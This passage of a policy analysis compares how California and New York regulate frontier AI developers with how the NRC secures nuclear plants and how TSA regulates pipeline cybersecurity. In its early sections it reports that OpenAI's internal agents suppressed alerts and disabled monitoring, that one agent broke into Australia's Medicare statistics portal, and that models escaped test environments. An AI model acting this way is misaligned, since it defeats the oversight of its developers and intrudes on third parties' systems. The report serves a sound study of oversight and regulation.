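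OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it. Under its proposal, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It would be unfair to read the request only as public relations, since the change would have covered OpenAI's own incident. OpenAI also knew best what the law had missed, so California was relying on a developer's expertise even to find the gap.

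The fourth kind of reportable incident, deception of the developer, may matter more in future. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether the agents used deception and whether the episode showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and an official needs technical knowledge to dispute it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily learn whether OpenAI filed one.

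On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

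A nuisance claim doesn't have to meet SB 53's threshold of harm, so the attorney general can act where the reporting duty doesn't apply. But the court would then have to decide what safeguards are adequate, while the two sides' experts disagree. The suit also shows a drawback of relying on disclosure. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report about the disabled monitoring and a research paper the company published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Other developers may decide to publish less, at least where the law gives them a choice.

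### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows more clearly what a reporting duty can and can't do. The federal parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.

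Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its security staff began validating the flaw on 14 September and confirmed it the next day with the help of penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems. Word did not reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. He said nobody was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but he criticised OpenAI's handling of the breach (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

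The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. Until Services Australia knew about it, any other attacker could have used the same hole. Prompt reports let victims close such holes, let a government warn other agencies that run similar software, and let officials check the company's account while the evidence is fresh.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. For about the first 54, there is no sign that it knew what its agent had done. A deadline that starts with discovery, as California's does, has no effect during that time. Only a duty to monitor agents could have shortened this period, and such a duty is part of what OpenAI asked California to add. The other 29 days passed after the security team had recorded the incident. A 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency.

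SB 53 would not have required a report on the breach, because it caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Australia would have had to rely on the US federal government to forward the report. Australia's Labor government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

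Services Australia had staff who could confirm the flaw once they saw the email, but the developer had no quick way to reach them, which led to the nine-day delay in Canberra. A duty to report achieves little if the report goes to an inbox that staff check once a day. California's dedicated portal should help, provided that someone qualified monitors it.

### New York's new office

New York gave a regulator more of the work than California did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law closer to California's. As in California, large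 developers have to publish a framework and follow it.

The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The office will evaluate large developers, monitor their compliance and publish an annual report, according to the local news article *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The original bill let the attorney general see the unredacted safety plan. Under the final version, the DFS office oversees the law and receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

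| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | Cal OES | DFS |
| Time to report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Review of developers' plans | No agency has a duty to review them | The new office evaluates large developers |
| Power to write further rules | Cal OES can accept equivalent federal reporting standards | The office has general rulemaking power |

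The last row may be the most important. If New York officials learn that developers' plans share a weakness, they can write a rule about it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the new office has rulemaking power. California officials who learned the same thing would generally have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

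DFS has enforced cybersecurity rules for financial companies since 2017, so it has some experience in judging whether a company actually carries out its security programme. Banks and AI laboratories both have to control who can reach valuable data. But a bank examiner will know much less about whether a model can break out of a sandbox, so the office will need to recruit people who can assess that.

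It is unclear how many AI specialists the new DFS office will get or how large its budget will be. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* described the office as "as-yet-unnamed". DFS normally charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. It could charge AI developers in the same way to pay for AI specialists, but only a handful of developers would share the bill, so the office would depend on each of them for a noticeable part of its income.

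### Learning first and prescribing later

Supporters of disclosure argue that a state can learn from companies' plans before it tells them what to do. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar sequence, in which the regulator builds its own capacity along the way. Published frameworks let anyone compare developers, and a state could eventually make the best common practice a minimum requirement. Disclosure costs the state little at the start because academics, journalists and rival companies read the documents for free.

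State officials can only read what the company wrote, however. A sentence about controls "proportionate to the risk" could describe an excellent system or a poor one. As the earlier numerical illustration showed, a planning rule can do more harm than good if the regulator almost never recognises a sham plan. California probably does better than that, because whistleblowers and outside researchers may spot some sham plans, and a company takes a legal risk if it lies. Those checks work best against false statements and do much less about a truthful description of weak security, which does not violate SB 53.

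In September 2026, while California was still learning about AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, two years after he had vetoed a tougher bill, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and companies would undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

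Cal OES's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, so the state proposed prescriptive requirements before SB 53 had produced any public results. The office was consulted on the recommendations and may have drawn on confidential reports. But the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, and the best-known of these became public because companies disclosed them outside SB 53.

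The state also got much of its expertise from outside advisers. Four advised on the recommendations: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and legal design; Alondra Nelson, a science policy scholar; and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. They know a great deal about AI and government, but none is mainly a computer security specialist. The governor's office relies on two newly signed laws for the checking. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

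A lack of public expertise probably influenced SB 53, since it was a stated reason for letting companies design their own practices. Politics also mattered. Newsom had rejected the stricter bill, and the new one mostly wrote into law a practice that the legislature said the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. Expertise is a weaker explanation for California's 2026 reversal on who should set the standards, because there is no public sign that the state gained many engineers in those 14 months. The run of incidents and Newsom's wish to contrast California with Washington's voluntary commitments are more likely causes.

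Expertise will matter again when officials write the baseline. They could copy the basic measures that RAND's specialists agreed on, but to write a rule on defending against foreign intelligence services, they would need knowledge that neither state's new law provides.

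## Nuclear power plants: the state defines the attacker and the operator defends

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, describes the attacker that a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. It calls this description the "design basis threat". The plant's operator pays for the defences and runs them, and the NRC tests them with mock assaults. The EU, by contrast, lets AI developers specify which attackers they will defend against.

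| Task | Government | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | The NRC writes the design basis threat | Comments on drafts |
| Choosing the defences | The NRC sets requirements and approves the plant's plans | Designs plans for its own site |
| Operating them | No role | Provides the guards, alarms and computer security |
| Testing them | The NRC inspects and runs mock attacks, but plans only to observe them after 2028 | Runs its own drills |
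| Responding to attacks beyond the company's means | The military and other federal agencies | Limits the damage |

### The attacker on paper

The NRC wrote its first design basis threat on its own initiative in 1977, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). That version covered attackers with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after an intrusion at a plant, the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and intelligence that extremists could organise such an attack.

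After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC issued emergency orders that it kept from the public. The agency did not loosen them once the emergency had passed, which suggests that haste was not the only reason for them. In 2007, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* rule made similar requirements generally applicable, drawing on what the agency had learned from applying the orders.

The current text, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider. They may split up and use several entrances. It also lists an internal threat, bombs on land vehicles or boats, and "a cyber attack", which it doesn't describe further. It doesn't mention aircraft or drones, or give a number of attackers. Operators get the details in documents the public can't see.

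The NRC's definition of the attacker covers only those "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". To apply this test, officials must know what attackers can do and how well private guards fight. The test also leaves room for arguments about cost, because a company that spent more on guards could defend against more, and operators have a reason to say their guards have reached their limit. In its explanation of the rule, the NRC says plants must defend "with high assurance", but the commissioners have told NRC staff that this means the same as "reasonable assurance".

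### Attacks by an enemy of the United States

The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (section 50.13) exempts companies that want to build a reactor from having to design it to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, made this exclusion a formal rule in 1967, during a dispute over two reactors that Florida Power & Light planned about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. The commission refused to consider the danger, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its refusal in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

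The Commission had given three reasons. A civilian company could not realistically predict how an enemy would attack or design a plant to withstand it. The country had always left defense against such attacks to the military, so that all citizens shared the burden. And much of the relevant information was secret, so a public licensing hearing was a bad place to discuss it. The court found that Congress had authorized the Commission to make this decision. Congress expected applicants to prove their plants secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have by 1984.

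The Atomic Energy Commission left this duty to the military because no power company could have carried it out, however well officials had explained the threat. A lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the exclusion, since the commission was also responsible for producing America's nuclear weapons and knew a good deal about what modern arms could do to a building.

The exclusion has proved narrower than its wording suggests. In 1994 the nuclear industry argued that it also covered vehicle bombs. The NRC replied that a power company can build a vehicle barrier but can't defend against missiles. In 2007 it added that the test is whether private guards could reasonably be expected to stop the attackers, whatever their nationality or sponsors. A plant must therefore be ready for a small armed team even if a foreign government sent it. The NRC's 2026 licensing rules for advanced reactors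 repeat the exclusion in *§ 53.110* (CustomsMobile).

### Attacks by aircraft

As a threat to a reactor, a hijacked airliner is somewhere between a truck bomb and a missile. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian campaign group, asked the NRC to require shields around reactors to protect them from aircraft. In 2005 Congress told the agency to consider air attacks when it revised the design basis threat.

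The NRC considered aircraft attacks but left them out of the threat that operators must defend against. It argued that other federal agencies were responsible for stopping an aircraft and that operators could limit the damage if one got through. Its engineering studies of a few plants had found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Other studies had found that, in the worst case, a crash could lead to a meltdown if several systems failed.

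Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the rule in court together with a local campaign group and the State of New York. It called planning to contain or clean up after an attack instead of preventing it irrational, and objected that the NRC had considered non-public communications when it wrote the rule. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC in 2009, with one judge dissenting in part. The court held that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection", according to Courthouse News.

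Under a March 2009 rule, operators must still have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

Leaving a duty to the state helps only if some part of the state performs it. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, notes that al Qaeda considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target in 2001 and rejected it partly because it wrongly thought the airspace was protected. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticised the NRC for decades. In 2006 the NRC held an exercise with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI to confirm who would do what if an aircraft attacked a plant.

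### Where the expertise comes from

The NRC gets much of its knowledge of attackers from other parts of government. It follows intelligence on threats to plants and sits on a joint committee with the Defense Department and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command help it plan mock attacks. The EU's AI Office has no comparable help with defining state attackers.

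The NRC learns about the plants from resident inspectors based at the sites and from security specialists who visit from regional offices. Its staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) put the existing programme at 287 hours of security inspection a year for each plant. Operators have a strong reason to cooperate, because the NRC can order a plant to shut down.

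The NRC charges operators for licences and inspections, and planned in 2026 to cap some of these fees. Because 55 operating plants pay fees, the NRC depends less on any one of them than New York's new AI office would depend on each developer if it were funded the same way, although some companies own several plants.

### A mock attack

By law, the NRC must evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years, including with a "force-on-force" exercise, in which a team simulates an attack on the plant. The NRC has run such exercises since 1991. Before September 11, 2001, each plant had one only every eight years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

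The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors walked around the plant, counted the defenders and studied their positions. They then used a model of the site to play through possible attacks and how the police and federal agencies would respond. With the advisers from Special Operations Command, they used what they learned to write scenarios that tested the plant's weak points.

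The mock attackers then tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool that holds spent fuel. A second guard force fought them while the regular guards continued to protect the plant. Both sides simulated weapons and explosives electronically. An exercise was "effective" if the guards successfully carried out their approved strategy, and "marginal" if the attackers destroyed some of the equipment they needed but not all of it.

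In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC canceled three more because of bad weather and a government shutdown. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. All eight led to "green" findings, the mildest of the NRC's four grades, which seems lenient for a failure to defend a reactor.

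Results used to be much worse. Lyman reports that mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the operators had strengthened their defences beforehand. The old and new exercises differ in their attackers and rules, and plants also improved their security after September 11, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the tests. Still, the exercises gave operators a regular reason to find and repair weaknesses.

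### Who plays the attacker

The NRC ended the programme in 1998 under pressure from the industry, which disliked the early results. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the test team, objected internally. After the dispute reached the press, the NRC restored the programme. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched, which Orrik dismissed as rubber-stamping. According to Lyman, the NRC was about to accept this proposal when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically impossible.

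The argument resumed in 2004, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often test its own guards, and the company could lose a contract if the guards did badly.

The NRC replied that its own staff designed and judged the exercises, that the mock attackers had to meet its standards, and that none of them would attack the plant where they normally worked. These rules removed the most obvious ways to cheat, but a mock attacker could still hold back a little, and only an experienced evaluator would notice. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, but let the agency decide how.

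### Computer security

The NRC's 2009 cyber security rule, section 73.54, requires operators to defend against attacks, up to the design basis threat, on the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency response. Operators identify these systems, choose protections and submit a plan to the NRC for approval.

In practice, the industry wrote most of the standard. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) found that 54 of the 55 operating plants had used the Nuclear Energy Institute's template for their plans, and one had used the NRC's own guide. Both documents list 147 controls, and the NRC has endorsed the industry's version, so operators do not simply set their own rules. The regime combines a management-based rule with a long checklist.

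Inspectors find the most problems in cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC relies on outside contractors for expertise in this area. Its staff want to use only one contractor per inspection and do the work in-house by 2029. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found the programme's guidance unclear and its expectations for keeping up training qualifications poorly defined.

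The NRC therefore seems to have less expertise of its own in hacking than in armed assault. For armed assault, it has written more of the standard itself and runs full mock attacks. This fits the idea that agencies keep the tasks they understand best, but the subject matter may also explain the difference. Computer systems vary more from plant to plant than guards and fences do. An evaluator can also see within hours whether mock attackers reached a pump, but an intruder in a network may wait for months before acting.

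### The cuts of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. In early April 2026 the commissioners approved a new inspection programme that uses about half the resources of the previous one, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Resident inspectors take over some of the specialists' work after limited extra training, and computer security inspections happen every three years instead of every two.

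The NRC also broke up its separate security office. It is moving most of that office's functions to the office that regulates reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), and is giving the security office's inspection work to a new chief inspector's office.

The mock attacks are changing too. Operators can now write the detailed scenario, although the NRC still selects the targets, routes of attack and attackers' abilities, and must approve the result. NRC staff also plan to evaluate an industry-written scoring method that would limit how many of those abilities one scenario can combine. An ineffective exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself. The NRC will also stop classing exercises as effective or ineffective, so its reports to Congress will no longer show how many plants failed.

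The commissioners shifted more of the testing to operators than their staff had proposed. The staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only one kind of attack. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision to keep one NRC exercise per inspection and have the agency inspect another that the operator runs. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to observe a single exercise conducted by the operator, which is close to what the industry proposed before September 11.

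NRC staff had some good reasons for changing the exercises. They wrote that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning, and that simulated fights can produce artificial results. An operator that doesn't fear a violation may also try harder to find its own weaknesses. But the staff warned that the quality of scenarios could vary and that the NRC might learn later about computer security flaws that operators had missed. Lyman calls the move to observation "legally dubious" because by law the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations. The NRC could answer that judging an operator's exercise is also evaluation.

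In June, the NRC also proposed looser security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones, including for computer security. The agency estimates that the change would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Lyman objects that local police are a poor substitute for trained private guards, but the group welcomed stronger protection against the theft of certain fuels. The rule was apparently still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor reform completed under Trump's order.

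Mock assaults are the best available measure of whether a performance-based rule is working against armed attacks on reactors. The NRC plans to hand these exercises over to the operators at about the same time as it gives them more freedom to choose their defences.

Politics explains these cuts better than a shortage of expertise does. They followed a presidential order and long industry lobbying, and the NRC had run mock attacks for 35 years with military advisers to help. Any loss of skill would come after the cuts, as inspectors get less practice. The commissioners have already told staff to find ways for security specialists to use their talents outside security oversight. In computer security, where the agency's own skills are weaker, they ordered a study of gaps in expertise before contractors leave.

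The commissioners also want the agency to respond promptly if plants' performance declines, but officials will have less evidence of a decline. Security findings already fell by 48% in 2025. The NRC attributes this partly to fewer problems at plants and partly to a change in how it inspects. From June, inspectors checked only the minimum number of samples, and the government shutdown stopped routine inspections for six weeks, so the lower total is weak evidence that plants became more secure.

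### What AI developers share with reactors

Like a reactor operator, a frontier developer is a private company whose security failures could harm many people outside the company, and it knows less than the government about how foreign states attack. A regulator with access to intelligence could write a design basis threat for model weights, perhaps starting from one of RAND's security levels. Developers would then all prepare for the same attacker instead of each choosing its own.

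Testing an AI developer's security would be harder than testing a nuclear plant's. A reactor stays in one place, and a mock attack team either reaches the critical equipment or fails to, whereas model weights can sit in several data centres, and a thief can copy them without removing anything. A force-on-force exercise fits into a short visit, but a realistic test of a developer might need months of quiet intrusion. A plant can also keep its most important controls off the internet, while a developer sells access to its models online.

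The threat also changes more slowly for reactors. The NRC waited 17 years before its first major revision of the design basis threat and another 13 before the 2007 rule, and the list of attackers was essentially the same in 2026. The list's omission of drones suggests that this pace may be too slow even for reactors. AI developers release new models every few months, and each one can be a more valuable target or help attackers find new ways in. Officials would therefore have to revise their description of the attacker often, and defend it against informed objections, because experts disagree about what state hackers can do.

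The NRC can also enforce its description of the attacker, because reactor operators need a licence that it can suspend or revoke. No American law requires a federal licence to train a frontier model, so even an excellent description of the attackers AI developers face would only be advice unless Congress or a state made it binding.

The enemy-of-the-state exclusion would work badly for AI if a government copied it literally. A military strike on an American reactor would be an act of war, and none has ever happened. Foreign espionage against technology companies is routine, so a developer excused from defending against enemy states could ignore the most likely serious thief. The NRC's 2007 reading would work better. A developer would have to stop any attacker up to a stated level of ability, regardless of who sent them, and a named federal agency would be responsible for stronger attackers.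 That agency would need the staff and legal authority to help before the weights were stolen.

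## Pipelines after the 2021 Colonial attack: detailed orders from an agency with few specialists

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, also oversees the security of the country's oil and gas pipelines. Until 2021 it had few pipeline staff and let companies choose their own defences. Then a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline, and within eleven weeks TSA had ordered companies to adopt specific technical measures by fixed dates, even though it still had very few cyber specialists. A lack of experts therefore does not always lead an agency to leave such choices to companies.

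### Voluntary guidelines and a staff of six

TSA issued security guidelines for pipelines in 2011 and revised them in 2018, but companies were free to ignore them. Its staff reviewed only companies that agreed to a visit. Companies decided which of their facilities were critical, and TSA chose sites to inspect from their lists. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had listed no critical facilities. TSA officials replied that operators were in the best position to judge, and that these companies had reported enough backup capacity to manage without any single site.

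TSA's pipeline security branch had 13 or 14 full-time staff from 2010 to 2013, one in 2014, and six in each year from 2015 to 2018. FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019) reported five in February 2019. TSA carried out no reviews of companies' security policies in fiscal year 2014, which officials blamed on a reorganisation and on budget cuts that restricted travel. Staffing affected how often officials reviewed companies' defences, but the rules stayed voluntary throughout these years, so companies chose those defences themselves regardless of the branch's size.

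The staff also lacked cyber skills. Six of the ten pipeline operators GAO interviewed, and three of the five industry associations, said the level of cyber expertise among TSA's staff and contractors could limit the agency's ability to review cybersecurity. TSA had a detailed staffing plan for airport screening but none that set out the skills its pipeline branch needed. It had last updated its risk ranking of pipelines in 2014, and its description of the ranking method did not specifically account for cyber threats.

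TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), accepted GAO's ten recommendations but called the finding of "significant weaknesses" "an unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. TSA's own workforce assessment, finished in May 2021, also found a lack of people with relevant cyber skills and certifications, and a need for 41% more staff, according to Gordon (2021) in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony on GAO's behalf.

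### The attack and the first directive

On 7 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company learned that criminals had put ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, on its business network. Colonial disconnected some of the industrial control systems that run the pipeline, to keep the attackers out, and this stopped the flow of fuel. Four days later federal agencies still had no sign that the attackers had reached those systems. Petrol ran short across the southeastern United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) says that 5,500 miles of pipeline were out of action for a week.

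TSA could respond quickly because it can issue security directives without notice or public comment. A 2001 law gave it this power, so a lack of legal authority does not explain why it relied on voluntary guidelines before the attack.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued the first directive on 26 May. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours to CISA, the national cyber agency. They also had to appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, compare their practices with TSA's guidelines, and plan how to close any gaps. The directive let operators choose their defences but required them to tell the government where they fell short. In *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), TSA's administrator, Pekoske, told the Senate in July that every operator under the directive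 had complied.

### The second directive

The directive of 19 July went much further, requiring operators to adopt specified measures against ransomware and other known threats, prepare a contingency and recovery plan, and have a third party review the design of their systems every year. TSA sent the text only to the operators concerned and restricted its disclosure (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

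Some details reached the press anyway. An article from that month, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, describes requirements to change all passwords, use multifactor authentication, and disable Microsoft macros, which are small programs inside office documents. The deadlines ran from 60 to 365 days. Operators could propose alternatives.

A week after TSA issued the second directive, its administrator, David Pekoske, said that TSA and CISA were still analysing the self-assessments from the first. TSA had therefore prescribed defences before it had fully established which ones the operators already had.

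### Passwords and patches

TSA's treatment of passwords shows how the versions differed. Under the voluntary guidelines, a company could set any password policy. The first directive required it to report where its practice fell short of the guidelines. The second reportedly required it to change every password by a deadline. Under the July 2022 revision, the company had to propose its own access controls, including limits on shared accounts, and get TSA's approval for them.

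Changing every password is harder on a pipeline than in an office, where an administrator can make all employees choose new ones overnight. A pipeline also depends on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps, often at remote sites. Some older controllers have a password that several people share or that the manufacturer built in. An engineer may have to visit the site to change it, and a mistake could lock staff out of equipment that is moving fuel. Patching, or installing updates that fix security flaws, is also difficult because it can require restarting a machine that the operator cannot stop without interrupting the flow.

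Operators told TSA that many of the requirements were unworkable for their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022). The law firm Bracewell (2022) explains that the earlier directives emphasised ordinary information technology and that the industry wanted more flexibility for the technology that controls physical equipment. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, called the deadlines "seemingly impossible to achieve". Companies have an interest in making such complaints, but TSA officials themselves acknowledged mistakes in the first directives in 2024, The Record reported.

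The 2022 version dealt with the patching problem by requiring policies that reduce the risk from unpatched systems, according to JD Supra's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Directive for Critical Pipeline and LNG Facilities*. The May 2025 version lets an operator patch by its own documented, risk-based method, as summarised in Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). An operator could presumably justify leaving a controller unpatched for some time if the controller were isolated from other networks.

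### Plans that TSA has to approve

In practice, the July 2022 revision works more like a management-based rule, although TSA (2022) described it as performance-based. It sets outcomes and lets operators choose how to achieve them, but each operator writes a plan and must follow it once TSA has approved it.

Operators had until 25 October 2022 to submit their plans, but TSA had no deadline for approving them. Until TSA approved a plan, the operator had to keep following the older, more prescriptive requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities*, 2022). A shortage of reviewers at TSA could therefore keep a company under rules that TSA had already decided to replace. After approval, the operator had 60 days to submit a plan for testing its defences. In its renewal, TSA (2023) required operators to submit an updated testing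 plan for approval every year and report the previous year's results.

Officials need more skill for this approach than they did for the second directive. An inspector with modest training can check whether a company changed its passwords by the deadline, but judging whether a proposed separation between office computers and pump controllers would stop an intruder requires an understanding of both systems.

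The earlier example with invented numbers showed that a regulator that rarely recognises a sham plan can do less harm by ordering a measure itself. A lack of expertise can also push an agency towards detailed orders because it can check compliance with them more easily than it can judge a company's reasoning. TSA may have been in a similar position in July 2021, but there is no public evidence that it reasoned this way.

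### Hired and borrowed expertise

TSA had been adding pipeline staff since a 2018 law. Pekoske said in July 2021 that their number had grown from six to 39, including a field team of 20. But the 39 included ten cyber specialists he expected to start within 60 days, after the second directive had gone out. Eight existing staff had completed comprehensive cyber training from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. Gordon gives a total of 34 staff for June. Senator Maria Cantwell complained at the July hearing that the staff had 2.7 million miles of pipeline to cover, according to FCW's *TSA ramps up fuel pipeline cyber strategy* (2021).

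TSA relied on other agencies for much of the technical knowledge behind the second directive. TSA (2021) says that CISA advised it on threats to pipelines and on technical countermeasures. Many of the measures came from NIST guidelines and recent CISA alerts. This help improved the directive, since TSA's own guidelines lacked several known defences against ransomware, as Gordon pointed out. CISA also had specialists in industrial control systems, but they could not know which controllers each company used or how it had connected them. The operators knew this, and TSA consulted them before issuing the directive. However, the department's inspector general, DHS OIG (2023), found that TSA had only partly addressed their feedback.

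An agency can borrow experts more easily to write an order than to check that companies follow it. CISA's specialists could help draft the directive once, but checking on operators takes staff year after year. DHS OIG concluded that the 2021 directives should strengthen pipeline defences if operators carried them out, but that TSA had not made sure they all did so on time. TSA had no standard procedures or formal system for following up, according to HSToday. The failure was as much administrative as technical, and better record-keeping could have fixed part of it.

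In January 2024 GAO also found that the directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. According to GAO testimony and The Record, by November 2024 TSA and its parent department had fully carried out only one of six recommendations, which was to assess the skills TSA's cyber workforce needed. TSA had made less progress on most of the tasks that depend on those skills.

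CISA, the agency that lent TSA its expertise, is rolling back services that support critical infrastructure, according to *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026). An agency that relies on another's experts can lose them through budget decisions it does not control.

### The permanent rule

TSA issued the directives as temporary measures and has kept renewing and revising them. In 2023 the inspector general recommended that TSA complete a permanent rule, and the agency proposed one in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (November 2024). The rule would cover 115 pipeline operators, along with railways, public transport agencies and bus companies. Pipeline operators would evaluate their cybersecurity every year, get TSA's approval for a plan to protect their systems, and have independent assessors test the results. They would have 24 hours to report an incident,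 twice as long as under the first directive.

The proposal keeps the approach of the 2022 revision, but the industry still objected to parts of it. At a hearing that month, the American Gas Association and the Association of American Railroads blamed TSA for the confusion its first directives caused and for repeating other regulators' requirements, according to The Record.

In June 2026 TSA had still not finalised the rule. The Congressional Research Service says that President Trump's order to reduce regulation could delay it, but that the effect is unclear. Meanwhile the directives have stayed in use. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) summarises a January notice under which companies that TSA designates as critical must still submit plans for approval.

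### Emergency, secrecy and political pressure

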